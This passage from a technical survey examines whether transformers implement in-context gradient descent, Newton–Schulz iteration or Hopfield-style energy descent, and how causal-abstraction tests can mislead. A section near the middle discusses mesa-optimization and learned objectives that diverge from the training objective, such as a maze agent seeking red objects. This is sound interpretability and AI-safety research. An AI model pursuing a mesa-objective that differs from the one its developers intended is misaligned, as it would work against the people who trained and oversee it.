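The other explanation is approximate arithmetic. A network might follow the steps of an algorithm but multiply accurately only for numbers of the size it was trained on. Liu and colleagues' linear attention model is a clear example. It computed gradients almost perfectly on its training problems but diverged on larger targets. Failure outside the training range therefore doesn't rule out an approximate algorithm within that range.

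All of these tests are consistent with the claim that one trained layer of linear attention takes a gradient step, and the altered examples strengthen it. They contradict the claim that GPT-2-type models learn least squares or gradient descent as a general procedure, because the models fail on problems that either method would solve. It is still plausible that the layers of these models approximate a fast iterative method on problems like those in training. But many different computations could give the same predictions on that limited range of problems, and the tests measure only the final predictions.

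## What it takes to show that a network runs a particular algorithm

Even on regression problems well inside the training range, Newton–Schulz can follow the same sequence of answers as gradient descent while skipping most of them.

### One sequence of answers, several algorithms

Write a for η/n and S for XᵀX, as before. Starting from w_0 = 0, gradient descent on the squared-error loss repeats

w_(k+1) = w_k − a(S w_k − Xᵀy)

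After k steps this gives w_k = P_k Xᵀy, where

P_k = a[I + (I − aS) + … + (I − aS)^(k−1)]

So k steps of gradient descent amount to a polynomial in S, of degree k − 1, applied to Xᵀy. Multiplying P_k by S makes all but two terms of the sum cancel, which leaves

I − S P_k = (I − aS)^k

Now start Newton–Schulz from M_0 = aI. Its update is M_(k+1) = 2M_k − M_k S M_k, so

I − S M_(k+1) = I − 2S M_k + S M_k S M_k = (I − S M_k)²

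The error is I − aS at the start and each step squares it. Therefore

I − S M_k = (I − aS)^(2^k)

This is the error of gradient descent after 2^k steps. M_k and P_(2^k) are the same polynomial in S, so the k-th Newton–Schulz output, M_k Xᵀy, equals gradient descent's output after 2^k steps.

In the earlier worked example, S = 5, Xᵀy = 10 and a = 0.1, so I − aS is 0.5. Newton–Schulz gives the weights 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, which gradient descent reaches after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

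Fu and colleagues start Newton–Schulz from a multiple of S instead, M_0 = αS. The same algebra then gives an error of (I − αS²)^(2^k), which is also the error after 2^k steps of gradient descent on a different loss, ½‖Sw − Xᵀy‖². This loss has the same solutions as the original one, so the outputs aren't even enough to identify which loss the algorithm descends. The identity also explains why Fu and colleagues found a linear match with Newton–Schulz and an exponential match with gradient descent. Three Newton–Schulz iterations per layer multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight, so the two patterns are largely the same finding.

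Suppose a network starts with an implicit weight of 1 and its first three layers produce 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. It could be running Newton–Schulz, or taking one gradient step in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third. It could also be using a doubling method, which stores the weight w and a matrix R that starts as I − aS. Each layer then replaces w with w + Rw and R with R².

To tell these apart, one could reset the implicit weight from 1.5 to 1 after the first layer. For Newton–Schulz, this means setting M to 0.1. The three algorithms then make different predictions:

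| Algorithm | State passed between layers | Weight after layer 2 | Weight after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton–Schulz | M | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| Gradient descent, two then four steps | w | 1.75 | 1.984 |
| Doubling | w and R | 1.25 | 1.328 |

Gradient descent and Newton–Schulz still approach the correct weight of 2. The doubling method settles at 1.333 because it never uses the labels again to correct an error in w. We can therefore infer from the outputs how much progress each layer makes, but not how it makes that progress.

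### Requirements for a convincing test

A strong case that a network runs a particular optimization algorithm would meet six requirements:

1. *Name the objective, the state and the update.* Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, do this for networks that predict the next observation s_(t+1) in a sequence. The objective is the sum of ½‖s_(t+1) − Φs_t‖² over the sequence so far, the state is the matrix Φ, and the update is a gradient step. Lutz and colleagues, by contrast, extracted a state and an update from their softmax model but no objective.
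2. *Predict intermediate states.* If each layer stores an implicit weight, for example, the theory should give its value after every layer.
3. *Change a state and predict the effect*, as in the reset above.
4. *Repeat layers.* An iterative rule should make predictable progress when one applies it more often than in training. This is a fair demand on looped transformers. In a network with separate weights, each layer may suit only its own position.
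5. *Beat rivals with equally many fitted numbers.* The GD++ match for a five-layer linear model used ten tuned numbers, so one fair rival would be a polynomial in S with ten free coefficients.
6. *Repeat the analysis on untrained networks.* Linear transformers, for example, maintain implicit weights even without training.

The sequence experiments by von Oswald and colleagues show both the value and the limits of predicting intermediate states. Their construction needs two consecutive observations in each token, but the input supplies only one, so they predicted that early layers would copy the previous observation into the current token. In trained transformers with seven softmax attention layers, a linear decoder recovered the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, and recovered older observations much less accurately. When the observations revealed only part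 of the system's state, good predictions required a longer history, and the decoder could recover about four past observations.

The prediction was correct and could have failed. But solving the same problem by Newton–Schulz or in closed form also requires pairs of consecutive observations, so the result supports all of these methods equally.

The evidence for a single trained layer of linear attention meets most of the six requirements, but the evidence for deep softmax models meets only a few.

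### Fitted readouts and flexible matching

A readout fitted separately to each layer, like those of Fu and colleagues, can add computation that the network doesn't perform. In the worked example, gradient descent has weights of 1 and 1.5 after its first two steps. If the residual stream contains predictions from both steps, a linear readout can compute 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, the exact answer. The result is exact only because the error halves at every step, but a fitted readout can also use weaker regularities, which makes the layers appear to converge faster than they do. Fitting the same readouts to an untrained network would show how much they can achieve alone.

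Choosing the number of steps afterwards to get the best match also makes a test weaker. Some number always matches best, so finding a best match for every layer is uninformative. The similarity measure that Fu and colleagues used ignores the overall size of the errors, so it treats errors of 0.4 and 0.2 on two examples as identical to errors of 0.04 and 0.02.

The even spacing of the matches, at about three iterations per layer, is more informative because the matching procedure doesn't force it, but it is still evidence about convergence speed. A stricter test would fix the correspondence between layers and iterations on one set of problems, then use it to predict every layer's error on problems with a different condition number.

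### Swapping activations between prompts

Causal abstraction is a general theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule. The network implements the algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions have the same effects in both.

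The usual test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, copies the activations that supposedly encode one of the algorithm's variables, and pastes them into a run on a base input. If the network runs the algorithm, its output should match what the algorithm would produce on the base input with that variable set to its value from the source input.

For example, a network might receive two pairs of shapes and decide whether both pairs have the same relation. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. If both pairs match, the answer is yes, and replacing the "first pair" variable with its value from an input whose first pair doesn't match should change the answer to no. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network where this works only after rotating the activation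 space, because the variables did not correspond to separate groups of neurons.

The same method can distinguish between regression algorithms. For example, the base can be the prompt with points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the source can be one with (1, 3) and (2, 6). Newton–Schulz computes M from the inputs alone, and both prompts have the same inputs, so swapping M should change nothing. If the network runs gradient descent, swapping the implicit weight after two steps would replace 1.5 with 2.25, and two further steps would give about 2.06 instead of 1.875.

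Interventions are necessary because observations can mislead no matter how much data one collects. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies networks that read three handwritten digits in red or green ink. In the observed images, the ink is red exactly when the digit is large, so reading the colour and reading the digit give the same outputs. The paper proves that any causal account inferred from these images alone will mispredict at least 36% of a set of interchange interventions for some network that fits all the observations. Interventions can eliminate wrong accounts, but the guarantee for those that remain assumes that the correct one is among 64 candidates, and nobody has a complete list of candidates for regression.

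### When a mapping does the work

Interchange interventions depend on a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and researchers usually have to train this mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the task it solves. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. The mapping can then in effect run the algorithm itself, by identifying the input from the activations and choosing new activations that produce the required output.

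This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Anna". Their algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, randomly initialized language models passed 100% of the interchange tests, although they could not do the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions removed much of the problem. In a 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings worked better roughly as the model itself improved during training, while an eight-layer nonlinear mapping was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled reason to assume that networks encode variables linearly. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because a linear mapping may miss real variables and an unrestricted one can find variables that the network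 doesn't use.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm under any such mapping, but deny that this necessarily explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs or after further training, which a contrived mapping is unlikely to do. In one of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments, the nonlinear mapping failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data, which supports this reply.

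Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also mislead. Suppose one direction in the activations separates two kinds of input, and an unrelated direction influences the output. A linear mapping can combine them into one apparent variable. Swapping that variable's value between inputs then turns a difference along the first direction into a change along the second. In one language model, they trained a mapping that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a model can be competent without computing it.

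A more plausible variable had the same problem. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might compute whether to carry a one. A two-dimensional subspace found with a nearly rotational linear mapping passed interchange tests for this variable. Yet removing the subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces. This strongly suggests that the model doesn't need the subspace to add, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Agreement under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network runs a particular algorithm, even with linear mappings.

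For regression, the safest mapping is one that theory fixes in advance. Von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built gradient step specifies what every label slot should contain, so there is almost nothing to fit. If researchers have to train a mapping, they can test it on larger labels or different condition numbers, and check whether removing the activations it identifies makes predictions worse.

### Whether regression steps make a learned optimizer

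A network that passed all these tests would run an optimization algorithm, but it might not be an optimizer in the sense used in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or similar for elements that score well on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimizer is the person who designed the cap, because the cap itself doesn't search for ways to keep the water in.

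Training a network is also a search, in this case over weights, and Hubinger and colleagues call this search the base optimizer. If it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and the objective of its internal search the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which an observer could infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap, which performs no search, has a behavioural objective, so matching outputs alone can't establish mesa-optimization.

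In-context gradient descent arguably qualifies as mesa-optimization. The implicit weights range over a space of possible models, and each step finds one with a lower in-context loss. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers for this reason. Every prompt in the regression task also has a new hidden weight vector, a feature they expect to favour mesa-optimization. Training can't prepare a separate answer for each vector, but a learned search can work on whichever problem is in the prompt.

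The case against calling such a network a mesa-optimizer rests on the words "search" and "explicitly represented" in Hubinger and colleagues' definition. In the hand-built gradient construction, no layer computes the loss or compares candidate weights. The layers store residuals and apply an update that happens to follow the gradient. Because the number of steps is fixed, the computation is a fixed polynomial in S applied to Xᵀy, and with one layer it is just a weighted sum of labels. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless call a single layer of this kind a mesa-optimizer. The dispute is partly about wording, since Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. A fixed number of regression steps satisfies a broad reading of their definition, but not one that requires the system to represent and evaluate an objective.

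Von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer to solve a least-squares problem exactly. Its objective is explicit, but the optimization was built in rather than discovered by training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such hard-coded optimization might reduce the pressure on training to produce a mesa-optimizer.

A network's behaviour on unfamiliar data is also relevant. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective when the data change, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. The GPT-2-type regression models do poorly by this standard, since they fail on larger labels.

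Even a clear case of in-context regression would differ greatly from a system that pursues goals in the world. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems such as a maze-solving agent that trains only with red doors and learns to seek red objects instead of doors. That agent chooses actions for their effects, whereas a regression model searches only for weights that fit the examples in its prompt and has no representation of what its prediction will cause. The regression model's mesa-objective can still differ from the base objective, but the result is an inaccurate prediction rather than a plan to pursue the wrong goal. For instance, if the labels are noisy, minimizing the error on the examples may give worse predictions for the query than ridge regression would.

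## Attention as a retrieval step in a Hopfield network

An energy function of the token vectors, unlike an in-context loss, needs no labelled examples. The best-known one for softmax attention comes from the Hopfield network, a model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. The network stores a set of patterns. Given a damaged copy of one, it changes the copy step by step, lowering an energy each time, until it reaches a local minimum, ideally the original pattern.

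### The original network and its successors

The network's state ξ is a list of d units, each +1 or −1, and the stored patterns x_1, …, x_N are lists of the same kind. (Here x_i is a pattern, not a regression input.) The weight between units j and k is

T_jk = (1/d) Σ_i x_ij x_ik

where x_ij is entry j of pattern i. Units have no connection to themselves. The energy is

E = −½ Σ_(j≠k) T_jk ξ_j ξ_k

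Up to a constant, this equals −(1/2d) Σ_i (x_i·ξ)², so the energy is low when the state closely resembles a stored pattern.

Each update picks one unit j, computes h_j = Σ_(k≠j) T_jk ξ_k from the other units, and sets ξ_j to the sign of h_j. If the unit flips, the energy changes by 2ξ_j h_j, where ξ_j is the old value. This change is negative because a unit flips only when its old value and h_j have opposite signs. Suppose the only stored pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the state is (−1, 1, −1, −1). Then h_1 is 0.75, so the first unit flips to 1 and the energy falls from 0 to −1.5.

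*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) notes that this proof requires symmetric weights and units that update one at a time. If all the units update together, the network can alternate between two states forever. The energy minimum it reaches may also be a blend of several stored patterns rather than a single one. In a large network of d units storing random patterns, recall breaks down above about 0.138d patterns.

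Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, blame this limit on the square in the energy, which lets many weak matches drown out one strong match. They replace it with a steeper function F:

E = −Σ_i F(x_i·ξ)

Suppose the state's dot products with two patterns are 10 and 8. The first pattern's term is 1.6 times the second's if F is a square, 2 times if a cube and 7.4 times if an exponential. With F(z) = z^r, the capacity grows as d^(r−1). For 100 units and error-free recall, Krotov and Hopfield's formula gives about 11 patterns for r = 2 and about 360 for r = 3. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) uses the exponential and proves that the capacity then grows exponentially with the number of units.

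### From the energy to attention

These networks have binary units, whereas attention works with real numbers. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extend the exponential version to real vectors. They take the logarithm of the sum and add a quadratic term that keeps the state from growing without limit. Leaving out constants, their energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ

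where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the best match dominates. Differentiating the logarithm produces softmax weights:

∇E(ξ) = ξ − Σ_i p_i x_i

p_i = exp(β x_i·ξ) / Σ_r exp(β x_r·ξ)

A gradient step of size η therefore gives

ξ_new = (1 − η)ξ + η Σ_i p_i x_i

With η = 1 the old state disappears, leaving

ξ_new = Σ_i p_i x_i

This is softmax attention with ξ as the query and the patterns as both keys and values. The usual scaling of attention scores corresponds to β = 1/√d_k.

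A step of size 1 is always safe here, whereas gradient descent on a regression loss can diverge if the step is too large. The quadratic term has curvature 1 in every direction and the logarithmic term can only reduce it, so each step lowers the energy by at least half the squared distance moved. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy converges and that the state can only settle at stationary points, which may be saddle points instead of minima. If there are finitely many stationary points, the state converges to one of them.

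Their capacity theorem assumes random patterns on a sphere. A pattern counts as stored if it has its own region in which every starting state converges to the same fixed point. With β = 1, a sphere of radius 3√(d − 1) in d dimensions, and a 0.1% chance of failure, the theorem guarantees only about 7 patterns for d = 20, but about 45 billion for d = 100. These figures don't carry over to the tokens of a text, which are far from random. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) distinguishes how many patterns a network can hold while a typical one is still retrievable from how many it can hold while every one is, which is a stricter test.

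One update is often enough to retrieve a stored pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues define a pattern's separation as x_i·x_i minus its largest dot product with another pattern. If the state starts close enough to a pattern, the error after one update shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. When several patterns are similar, the state settles near their average, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. If no pattern stands out, the state settles near the average of all of them.

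### Retrieval with two patterns

Let the patterns be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the state start at (0.8, 0.2). At β = 5 the scores are 4 and 1, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.953 and 0.047. At β = 1 the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weights are 0.646 and 0.354.

| Steps | State at β = 5 | State at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0.953, 0.047) | (0.646, 0.354) |
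| 2 | (0.989, 0.011) | (0.572, 0.428) |
| 3 | (0.993, 0.007) | (0.536, 0.464) |
| Limit | (0.993, 0.007) | (0.5, 0.5) |

At β = 5 the network retrieves the first pattern almost exactly, but at β = 1 it drifts to the average of the two patterns and loses the information in the starting state. For these patterns the change happens at β = 2, and below that value every starting state ends at the average.

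### Attention heads in trained models

Ramsauer and colleagues used the different kinds of fixed point to classify the attention heads of BERT, a transformer language model that reads text in both directions. For each head they counted how many of the largest attention weights it takes to reach a total of 0.90, and took the median over many sequences. With 512 tokens, the classes and the layers where they were most common were:

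| Median count | Interpretation | Where common |
|---|---|---|
| More than 256 | Average over nearly everything | First layers |
| 65 to 256 | Large metastable state | Middle layers |
| 17 to 64 | Medium metastable state | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Small metastable state or single pattern | Middle layers |

They also trained a smaller BERT model and found that many heads in its middle layers switched to the narrowest class after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, around the time the training loss dropped sharply.

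The counts describe how widely each head spreads its attention, but they are weak evidence of retrieval, because any softmax produces weights to count whether or not the model lowers an energy. The weights after one step also do not determine the fixed point. In the two-pattern example, the state (0.8, 0.2) at β = 1 and the state (0.6, 0.4) at β = 3 both produce weights of 0.646 and 0.354, but repeated updates take the first to the average of the two patterns and the second to about (0.93, 0.07), close to a single pattern.

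A more recent survey also suggests that heads are hard to sort into types. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examines all 1,024 heads of the language model Mistral-7B on passages from novels. It excludes attention to "sinks", tokens that attract attention almost regardless of their content. Nearly all the heads mix several operations, such as reading distant content and passing information between nearby tokens. In the median head, the most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of the remaining attention.

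### Replacing the state and adding to it

A Hopfield step of size 1 replaces the state, whereas a transformer layer adds the attention output to the residual stream. In the example at β = 5, adding the output gives (1.753, 0.247) and raises the energy from −0.47 to −0.19, and a second addition raises it to 1.07. Adding is still a gradient step on the energy without its quadratic term. That function has no minimum in this example, because it keeps falling as the state grows.

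Normalization partly restores the match with the Hopfield update. The sum (1.753, 0.247) is twice (0.876, 0.124), the point where a Hopfield step of size ½ would end. If each layer divided the residual stream by the number of vectors added so far, successive layers would take steps of size 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Real normalization instead rescales the vector to a roughly fixed length, which in effect changes β from layer to layer. An MLP could also subtract the old state, but the architecture doesn't require it to.

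Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, add the missing term to the model. Their layer computes αx plus (1 − α) times the attention output, which reduces to plain attention only at α = 0. They also restore a second variable of the Hopfield network that the usual derivation drops. In a transformer, this variable becomes a running average of the attention scores across layers. With α = 0.5, these changes lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model from 22.87 to 20.70 (lower is better). In a model based on the newer LLaMA design, perplexity fell only from 14.49 to 14.29. Hopfield theory is therefore a useful source of designs, but improving a transformer by making it more like a Hopfield network does not show that the unmodified model already performs retrieval.

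### Separate keys and values

*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy (2026)* claims that "every attention head implicitly minimizes" the Hopfield energy, but its derivation assumes that the keys and values are the same, which is not true of ordinary transformers.

Ramsauer and colleagues let the values differ from the keys by retrieving a mixture of keys and then multiplying it by a value matrix, so the values can contain only information that is in the keys. A standard transformer computes its values directly from the token vectors, which have 768 numbers in BERT's base version, compared with 64 for each key. Any softmax head still computes the same attention weights as a Hopfield step on the query, but it uses them to average the values rather than the keys.

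When the values are separate from the keys, there may be no energy function that attention minimizes. Suppose the keys represent the days of the week and each key's value is the following day. With sharp attention, Monday retrieves Tuesday, Tuesday retrieves Wednesday, and after seven steps the state is back at Monday. Any energy function would then be back at its starting value, so it can't have fallen at every step. The lookup is still useful as a memory.

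*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) shows that the attention update follows a gradient exactly when its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. This restricts how the value and output matrices can relate to the query and key matrices. Multiples of the identity matrix satisfy the condition, but trained matrices might not.

Shyam, Pilault and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Attention*, do write attention with separate values as a gradient, using the function

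F(ζ) = log Σ_i exp(q·k_i + ζ·v_i)

The function's gradient at ζ = 0 is exactly the attention output. However, ζ is an auxiliary vector that the model never updates, so this identity doesn't mean that the token vectors move along the gradient of an energy. Shyam and colleagues use the identity to speed up computation across several processors.

### Changing patterns and single steps

A Hopfield network's stored patterns stay fixed while its state is updated. In a transformer, the patterns come from the tokens, which every layer changes, and each layer also has its own key matrix. A layer can therefore lower the energy defined by its own keys, but the next layer has a different energy function. Hu, Zou and Xu (2025), in *Hyperspherical Energy Transformer with Recurrent Depth*, note that Ramsauer and colleagues' update describes one query changing independently, not many tokens changing together.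 Describing the joint update of all the tokens, or including the MLP, requires a different energy function.

Most transformers also apply each layer only once. This matters little when one update retrieves a well-separated pattern. For other tasks, one step can be better than many. Smart and colleagues trained a single attention layer to clean up a noisy vector in a prompt that also contained 500 clean vectors. They prove that if all the clean vectors have the same length and the noise variance is σ², one update with β = 1/σ² approaches the best possible guess as the number of clean vectors grows.

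The two-pattern example shows why further steps can hurt. Suppose the clean vector is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), the noise variance is 1, and the noisy vector is (0.8, 0.2). The guess with the lowest expected squared error is (0.646, 0.354), which is exactly the result of one step at β = 1. Repeating the step moves the guess towards (0.5, 0.5), which does not depend on the noisy vector.

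Training from random weights produced relevant matrices close to multiples of the identity, as predicted, but their scale did not always match the theory. On vectors drawn from tight clusters, the trained β was about 5.1, compared with 10 in the formula for infinitely tight clusters, although many combinations of scales gave similar errors. This is good evidence that one attention layer can learn a Hopfield gradient step when the task calls for it. Smart and colleagues leave open whether deeper models perform several such steps on more complex tasks.

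## Deriving a whole transformer block from an energy function

The Hopfield energy covers only a single query moving among fixed patterns. For a full transformer block to be a descent step, some energy function must depend on all the token vectors together, and its gradient must contain both the attention and MLP updates.

### Two energies and their gradients

For attention, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, use an interaction energy with one term for every pair of tokens. Write B for W_QᵀW_K, so that token i's attention score for token j is x_i·Bx_j, and let β be the scaling of the scores. The energy is

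E_int = (1/2β) Σ_ij exp(β x_i·Bx_j)

Token i appears in this sum both as the first member of a pair and as the second. Differentiating both appearances gives

∂E_int/∂x_i = ½ Σ_j exp(β x_i·Bx_j) Bx_j + ½ Σ_j exp(β x_j·Bx_i) Bᵀx_j

The first sum is attention without the softmax normalization, with Bx_j as the value. The second sum weights each token j by how strongly j attends to i, and standard attention has no such term. If B is symmetric, the two sums are equal and the gradient is Σ_j exp(β x_i·Bx_j) Bx_j.

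The energy for the MLP treats each token separately. Let w_m be row m of W_1, leave out the biases, and let F be a function whose derivative is σ. Then

E_MLP = −Σ_i Σ_m F(w_m·x_i)

∂E_MLP/∂x_i = −Σ_m σ(w_m·x_i) w_m = −W_1ᵀσ(W_1x_i)

A descent step therefore adds W_1ᵀσ(W_1x_i) to the token. This is an ordinary MLP, except that its second matrix must be the transpose of its first. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, F(z) is ½ max(z, 0)².

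Attention with the value Bx_j moves the tokens in a direction that increases the interaction energy E_int, so both parts of the block lower E_MLP − E_int. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that if B is the identity and all tokens have length 1, E_int is largest when the tokens coincide. This attention therefore pulls tokens together, and reversing the sign of the values pushes them apart.

### What a gradient rules out

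The update can follow a gradient only if its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, is again symmetric. The Jacobian now covers all the tokens together, so a small change to token 2 must affect the update of token 1 in the same way as a small change to token 1 affects the update of token 2.

Softmax attention fails this test even with the simplest weights. Suppose the tokens are single numbers, x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, and every weight matrix and β equal 1. The attention output of token 1 changes at a rate of 0.07 as x_2 increases, but the output of token 2 changes at a rate of 0.5 as x_1 increases. Without the softmax's division, both rates are 1. The division breaks the symmetry because each token has its own divisor, Z_i = Σ_j exp(β x_i·Bx_j).

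There are two ways to repair this when B is symmetric. *Sinkformers* (2021) changes the attention weights so that the attention each token gives and the attention it receives each sum to one. The resulting update follows a gradient in the space of token distributions, whereas the standard softmax update does not. Geshkovski and colleagues keep the softmax but change how they measure distance, weighting the movement of token i in proportion to Z_i. Steepest ascent under this measure is exactly softmax attention, and each token moves along the gradient of E_int with its own step size, 1/Z_i. Since these step sizes are all positive, small enough steps still raise E_int.

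The other restrictions are harder to remove:

- *Values.* W_O W_V has to equal B, so the query and key matrices also determine what a head writes. In an ordinary transformer, a head can search for one feature and copy another.
- *MLP weights.* The MLP's Jacobian is generally symmetric only if each hidden unit's outgoing weights are a multiple of its incoming weights. Such a unit can strengthen or weaken the feature it detects, but it can't detect one feature and write a different one.
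- *Causal mask.* Earlier tokens affect later ones but not the reverse, so the Jacobian can't be symmetric unless the tokens ignore one another.
- *Separate layers.* As with the Hopfield energy, layers with different matrices have different energies, so a step that lowers one may raise another.

### Attention received from other tokens

Taking a logarithm builds the softmax's division into the energy, as in the Hopfield network. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, apply this to all tokens at once:

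E_att = −(1/β) Σ_i log Σ_(j≠i) exp(β q_i·k_j)

Token i appears in its own logarithm as a query and in every other token's logarithm as a key. With a_ij for the attention weight that token i gives to token j, the descent direction is

−∂E_att/∂x_i = W_Qᵀ Σ_j a_ij k_j + W_Kᵀ Σ_j a_ji q_j

The part with a_ij is standard softmax attention with tied values. The part with a_ji again comes from the attention that token i receives, and Hoover and colleagues call it crucial for lowering the energy when the layer runs repeatedly.

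A standard attention step can raise the energy because it omits the term for the attention each token receives. Suppose two tokens both equal (1, 0), the query matrix is the identity, and the key matrix maps (a, b) to (2b, −a). Each token can attend only to the other, so both attention weights are 1. With β = 1, the energy is −q_1·k_2 − q_2·k_1, which starts at 0. Both keys are (0, −1), so a standard attention step of size 0.1 moves both tokens to (1, −0.1), raising the energy to 0.2. The received attention adds (0, 2) to each token's update direction. Including it moves both tokens to (1, 0.1) instead, lowering the energy to −0.2.

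If token 1 alone had taken the standard step, its own part of the energy would have fallen from 0 to −0.1. But the step also changes token 1's key, which would have raised token 2's part from 0 to 0.2. Standard attention has no term for this effect on the other token. A designer can add that term and lower one energy for the whole sequence, or give each token its own energy and treat the other tokens as fixed.

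### Blocks that lower one shared energy

Hoover and colleagues take the first option. Their Energy Transformer replaces the stack of layers with a single block that runs repeatedly, so the energy stays the same throughout. Attention and the MLP act in parallel, because the gradient of a sum of two energies is the sum of their gradients. In an ordinary block, the MLP receives the output of attention.

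Layer normalization needs separate treatment. If g_i is the normalized version of token i, the block changes x_i in the direction −∂E/∂g_i. This is not the gradient with respect to x_i itself. But the derivative of g_i with respect to x_i is a symmetric matrix M_i with no negative eigenvalues, so the energy changes at a rate proportional to

−Σ_i (∂E/∂g_i)·M_i(∂E/∂g_i)

which is never positive. The proof covers infinitely small steps, and a real network takes finite ones. For this modified block it is an exact derivation, with attention, MLP, residual connection and normalization all included. The design assumes that tokens can attend in both directions, which suits tasks such as filling in masked parts of an image. A causal mask breaks the guarantee.

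Hu and colleagues use nearly the same mathematics with the opposite sign. They argue that attraction between tokens would eventually collapse them into one point, so their model, Hyper-SET, minimizes an energy that pushes tokens apart within each attention head:

E = (1/β) Σ_i log Σ_j exp(β z_i·z_j)

Here z_i is token i after it has been multiplied by the head's matrix and normalized. The same matrix produces the queries, keys and values, and the update again contains both the attention a token gives and the attention it receives. A second energy, with the same form as E_MLP, pulls each token towards a set of learned directions. A small additional network computes the step sizes from the iteration number and the initial token.

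The disagreement about the sign is a problem for the wider claim that transformers minimize an energy. Attention aligns queries with keys in Hoover and colleagues' model and separates tokens in Hu and colleagues' model, yet both models work. The general form of a transformer block therefore doesn't determine what it would be optimizing.

### A separate energy for each token

Language models need the causal mask, which favours the other option. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, give token i a variable x that starts at its current vector h_i. The vectors h_1, …, h_i stay fixed while x moves. For one head the energy is

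E_i(x) = −(1/β) log Σ_(j≤i) exp(β x·W_QᵀW_K h_j)

−∂E_i/∂x = W_Qᵀ Σ_j a_ij W_K h_j

At x = h_i this is exactly causal softmax attention, with W_V = W_K and W_O = W_Qᵀ. The received attention disappears because only x varies. E_i is also concave, so it never lies above its tangent, and a gradient step of any size lowers it.

Xu and colleagues treat the gated MLP of recent language models in a similar way. A gated MLP multiplies each hidden unit by a second number computed from the same token:

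W_down[(W_gate h_i) ∘ σ(W_up h_i)]

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. If the gate γ = W_gate h_i stays fixed, this is a descent step on −γ·φ(W_up x), where φ acts on each entry and has derivative σ, provided that W_down is the transpose of W_up. The gate matrix remains free, which makes this restriction milder than the one on a plain MLP. However, gates can be negative, so this energy is not concave in general and a large step may raise it. Xu and colleagues tried a version that takes the signs of the gates into account, but it performed worse.

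Many language models encode positions by rotating queries and keys. In this derivation the values come from the same matrices as the keys, so they would have to rotate too, and every query would need its own set of values. To avoid the extra memory use, Xu and colleagues subtract from each score a penalty that grows with the distance between tokens. The penalty appears inside the exponential in the energy, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

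This derivation is also exact, and its attention layer is closer to a standard one than Hoover and colleagues' is. But its result is weaker because it doesn't imply that any single quantity falls from the first layer to the last. After each layer, all the fixed vectors change and the next layer has different weights, so the tokens descend a new energy each time.

Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, obtain a result about many steps by running one block repeatedly. Each token has an energy that depends on itself and the tokens before it, and all tokens take steps at once:

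x_i ← x_i − η ∂E_i/∂g_i

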